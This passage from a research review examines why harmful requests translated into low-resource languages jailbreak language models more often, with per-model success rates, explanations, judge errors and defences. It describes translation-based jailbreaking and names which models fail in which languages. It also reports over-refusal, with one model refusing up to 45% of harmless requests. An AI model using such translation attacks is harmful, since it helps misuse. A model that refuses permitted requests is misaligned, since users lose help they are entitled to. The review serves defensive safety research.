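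The subtraction step helps produce this result because it discards neurons that are important for ordinary requests before the test begins. Some of these neurons may also be necessary for refusal, since detecting harm in a request depends on first processing its meaning. Li and colleagues found that overlap dropped after the same step, which suggests that the most consistently selected components are often also needed for ordinary requests.

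Chen and colleagues found that safety neurons overlapped considerably with helpfulness neurons but were distinct from reasoning neurons. When they set the shared neurons to their activations from helpfulness training, the models became less safe, and using the activations from safety training made the models less helpful. A mathematics test would not reveal this conflict. Freezing the shared neurons to preserve safety could also limit later training for helpfulness. Li and colleagues report that earlier studies disagree about whether freezing protects safety.

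## Why harmful requests succeed more often in low-resource languages

Tests of released models since 2023 have found that harmful requests succeed much more often in some languages than in others. The size of the gap depends on the model and on whether researchers count every failure to refuse or only answers that contain something harmful.

### The 2023 results

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests, in English and machine-translated into 12 other languages, and had human annotators label the answers. GPT-4 complied with 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The often-quoted 79% is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of those four low-resource languages. The average for a single one was 35%. In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of the answers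 were neither harmful nor refusals. GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request into English.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 requests. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of them in English and to an average of 14.9% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For GPT-4, the rates were 1.0% and 10.2%. The amount of text available in a language only roughly predicted the rate of unsafe answers. ChatGPT's rate was 28.3% in Bengali but 7.9% in Swahili, lower than the 18.1% in Thai, which has much more text online.

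### Recent models

The gap has nearly closed in some recent models and remains wide in others. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in English and African languages. The table shows the percentage of 100 directly translated requests that got a harmful answer. Each percentage point is one request, so small differences may be noise.

| Model | English | Swahili | Amharic | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
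|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 34 | 34 | 58 |
| Grok-4.3 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 7 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 22 | 27 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks as safe as the larger Claude models in English, but its rate in Yoruba is about eight times theirs.

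Developers' own tests can miss such gaps. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian and found minimal differences, but none of these languages is low-resource by Deng and colleagues' definition. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's overall performance on safeguards as comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but an overall comparison can't show whether the model is weaker in a particular language, such as Igbo.

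English is not always the safest language for open models. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested 200 harmful requests in up to 60 languages. Translation raised the attack success rate from 0% to 13.7% for Olmo 3.1 32B but lowered it from 13.0% to 5.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate stayed at or below 0.5% with or without translation.

Government institutes from eight countries and the European Union found a moderate gap between languages in two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), human annotators judged answers in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. On average, they rated 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's, and every language was within roughly 10% to 15% of English. On requests about private information,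 English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, conclude that translating a request is now mostly ineffective as an attack. Of the seven commercial models they tested, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). They contrast this with the 83.5% that Deng and colleagues measured for ChatGPT in Swahili in 2023, but that test added an instruction meant to defeat the model's safety training. Without the instruction the rate was 7.9%, so the comparison shows no improvement. Marx and Dunaiski also used only 47 translated requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5's results in Yoruba show that plain translation can still work.

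### Harmful answers and useless ones

Akinode and colleagues sorted answers into three groups: harmful, refused and off target. An off-target answer neither refuses nor does what the user asked, usually because the model seems not to have understood. The next table averages results across three sets of requests, two of which refer to African people, places and institutions. The figures for African languages cover six languages.

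| Model | Harmful, English → African | Refused, English → African | Off target, English → African |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% → 9.3% | 90.7% → 83.1% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% → 2.4% | 76.0% → 53.6% | 21.9% → 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% → 7.5% | 80.7% → 79.9% | 8.4% → 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% → 32.6% | 81.0% → 43.4% | 5.0% → 24.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% → 10.7% | 93.4% → 68.4% | 1.9% → 20.9% |
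| Average of 16 models | 15.8% → 17.2% | 78.1% → 62.7% | 6.1% → 20.1% |

Refusals fell by 15.4 points on average in African languages, and a study that counted only refusals would report the whole drop as failures. Harmful answers rose by 1.4 points. The other 14 points are off-target answers, which are of little use to someone who wants to cause harm.

Aziz and colleagues counted refusals, so the 44-point drop they found in low-resource languages doesn't show that harmful answers rose by 44 points. Many of the models' answers may have been useless. On a multiple-choice exam in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, the same three models scored between 23% and 35%, while guessing would score 25%.

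A low rate of harmful answers does not show that a model is safe. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found lower attack success in several low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but the models rarely refused in those languages either. The paper calls this "robustness-by-failure". This protection may disappear as models improve. On the locally written Amharic requests, Grok-4.3 gave fewer off-target answers than Grok-3 (27% compared with 50%) but more harmful ones (18% compared with 13%).

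Off-target and mistaken answers can also hurt people who ask in good faith. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites a case in which a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe. A test made up only of harmful requests would miss that failure.

### Five explanations

The table lists five possible reasons for the gap and what we would expect to see if each were the main one.

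| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model does not understand the request | Many off-target answers, and similar trouble with harmless requests |
| The safety data lacked the language | Failures where examples are missing, and improvement when developers add them |
| The model understands the request but does not register it as harmful | Good answers to harmless requests, but internal states that barely distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones |
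| The model registers the harm but does not refuse | Internal states that distinguish the two, without a refusal |
| Local names and references hide the harm | More harmful answers to local versions of a request, even in English |

Most studies translate the whole request. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* points out that this changes the language of every part at once, so a rise in harmful answers could come from translating the instruction, the harmful detail or both.

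Poor understanding of requests explains much of the fall in refusals but less of the rise in harmful answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to summarise, in English, the aim of harmful requests. The models identified the aim of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% across four lower-resource languages. A model that can't tell what a request is for has little basis for refusing it or for giving useful help.

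*SpeechJBB* (2026) uses this reasoning to test the explanation on spoken requests. When speakers mixed two languages, the share of harmless requests that models carried out fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, while the share of harmful answers rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. Harmful answers should have become rarer too if lost understanding were the only effect. One model, Voxtral, handled 68.5% of the harmless mixed-language requests correctly and gave harmful answers to 49.8% of the matching harmful ones, so a lack of understanding can't explain all of its failures to refuse.

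Partial understanding could still be a cause. A model might understand enough of a request to answer it but miss the word that makes it harmful. One result from Akinode and colleagues fits this explanation. When they made the African-language requests easier to understand by mixing in English, as many bilingual speakers do, models refused more often and gave fewer off-target answers. Harmful answers also became slightly less common on average, by 0.9 to 7.9 points in the six models they report in detail.

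**Missing safety data.** Deng and colleagues also tested SeaLLM-v2, a model whose developers gave it extra training in Southeast Asian languages. Its rate of unsafe answers was 2.9% in Vietnamese, 4.4% in Thai and 6.0% in Javanese, but 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili. The extra training also improved its general command of the first three languages, so better understanding could explain some of the difference.

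If missing data were the main cause, failures should also cluster in the subjects that the data omit. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found no native-language examples about self-harm or sexual content in either group of African languages they examined. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT's safeguards were unusually weak on weapons in Bengali and on substance abuse in Thai. This pattern fits gaps in the training data, but nobody can check that explanation without access to OpenAI's data.

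The safety training described earlier also helped in most languages outside its training set, so a model does not need examples in every language. But the weak gains in Zulu and Hausa suggest that examples may still be necessary in languages where the model performs poorly.

A model may comply with a harmful request because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm but doesn't act on it. Its answers alone can't separate these two explanations. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* describes a case in which Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, and concludes that the model understood the intent but failed to pass it on to the refusal mechanism. The fluent answer shows that Mistral understood the request, but it would have written the same answer if it had never recognized the request as harmful. *Aligned in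 Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) leaves the same ambiguity. It tested five small commercial models on derogatory speech in Bangla and found in six experiments that they could understand the speech but fail to contain it.

The experiments on models' internal states described earlier suggest that both failures occur, and that the balance between them depends on the model.

Akinode and colleagues found more harmful answers when requests mentioned African people, places and institutions, including when the requests were in English. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 2% of the original English requests, 11% of versions adapted to African settings and 20% of requests that people in Nigeria had written. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 1%, 7% and 9%. However, the adapted requests contained more detail than the originals, and the researchers had removed locally written requests that GPT-5.2 easily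 refused. Either difference could have raised the rates.

*How I Aligned Your Model* replaced generic terms in translated requests with local names, sometimes rephrasing the words around them. Five of the seven leading models then gave fewer harmful answers on one set of requests, and six of the seven did on the other. When the surrounding wording stayed the same, the generic and local versions succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that worked in either version worked in both. Local references seem to affect which requests succeed more than how many, which makes them worth including in tests but a poor explanation of the gap between languages.

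### Errors in translation and judging

Bad translation can lose the harmful part of a request, but it can also turn the request into nonsense and make a model look safer than it is. In Deng and colleagues' test, using machine translation instead of human translation made little difference overall. ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers outside English was 10.2% with human translations and 11.2% with machine translations.

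Marx and Dunaiski instead conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in longer conversations. They first used machine-translated conversations, then had native speakers correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves.

| Language | Harmful, machine-translated | Harmful, native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
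| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

The English results undermine their conclusion, because English needed no translation, yet its rate rose by 15 points, more than the rates for Zulu and Xhosa did. Unlike a fixed script, people could adapt to the models' replies, which may explain most of the rise in every language. But poor translation probably contributed to the low starting rates in Zulu and Xhosa, where the models produced more unrelated or meaningless text.

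Automated judges add a second source of error. For each language, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label a sample of answers, then compared the majority label with the one from GPT-4.1, the judge used for their main results. The labels matched for 80% of answers in Swahili, 70% in Hausa, 61% in Yoruba, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Newer judges matched the speakers only slightly more often overall. A gap of a few points between models in Amharic or Igbo is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

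A language's resource level doesn't fully predict how well a judge will do. In the government institutes' exercise, the judge and the human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). In Swahili, they disagreed on 5% or less. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers, so a study without human annotators would have undercounted the failures.

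Judging whether a model refused is easier than judging whether its answer is harmful. Aziz and colleagues' refusal judge matched human judgments on 92.5% of a sample of 600 answers. But judging refusal alone doesn't separate harmful answers from useless ones, so neither measure is enough by itself.

Testing only one version of each request also hides failures. *How I Aligned Your Model* filled each sentence template with several harmful details. Testing one version per template would have missed about half of the templates that produced an unsafe answer.

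### Defences and their costs

One defence screens the model's inputs or outputs with a separate classifier, without changing the model. If the classifier is weak in the user's language, developers can translate the text into English first. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues in which this approach detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages. The approach needs a usable translation system and adds a step for every message. Translation can also change harmful meanings that depend on local context, as other work cited in the review found, so the classifier may miss them.

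Classifiers trained for a region avoid the translation step. According to the same review, SEALGuard, built for Southeast Asian languages, improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over LlamaGuard, an English-centred classifier. LionGuard 2, built for Singapore, outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, and adding naively translated training data made it worse. These results suggest that local data helps, but they don't establish whether a regional classifier beats translation, because the comparisons were with other classifiers on different tests. CultureGuard needed 386,000 examples in nine languages, which would be hard to collect for Chichewa or Twi. ConsistentGuard outperformed larger classifiers with only 1,000 examples, so future classifiers may need less data.

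Developers can also retrain the model. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT write and translate its own safety examples, then fine-tuned it on 500 question-and-answer pairs in ten languages. The rate of unsafe answers outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. But the model's average score on two tests of general ability also fell as the share of safety examples in the training data rose, from 46.7% with none to 41.4% with 30% and 35.3% with only safety examples. Deng and colleagues suspect that the short, uninformative refusals in the training data partly caused this drop.

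Even with larger datasets, safety training can make models worse at other things, as it did for most of the models in *How I Aligned Your Model*.

| Model | General knowledge, before → after | School mathematics, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.6% → 61.7% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.1% → 62.3% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% → 63.6% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

The researchers suggest that the ordinary instructions they mixed into the training data may have been too poor in quality to preserve mathematical skill, in which case better data could reduce the loss. Copying refusals from a stronger model can also make the problem worse. The review cites a study in which this raised attack success by up to 16.6 points because some of the copied refusals were ambiguous. Filtering those out reduced the damage.

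Adjusting activations while the model runs takes less compute. Aziz and colleagues' method added between 0.7% and 2.2% to the time needed to write an answer and barely changed exam scores, though those scores were already close to chance. But the method only partly closed the gap, and using it requires access to the model's internals.

All these defences can block harmless requests, and the safest models in a test are sometimes the ones that refuse most. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, GPT-OSS-20B answered at most 0.5% of the translated harmful requests but also refused 32% to 45% of the harmless versions. Qwen3.5-27B was equally hard to misuse and refused only 3.5% of the harmless versions in one set of requests and 17.0% in the other. A model can therefore keep its rate of harmful answers low in many languages without refusing a third of harmless requests.
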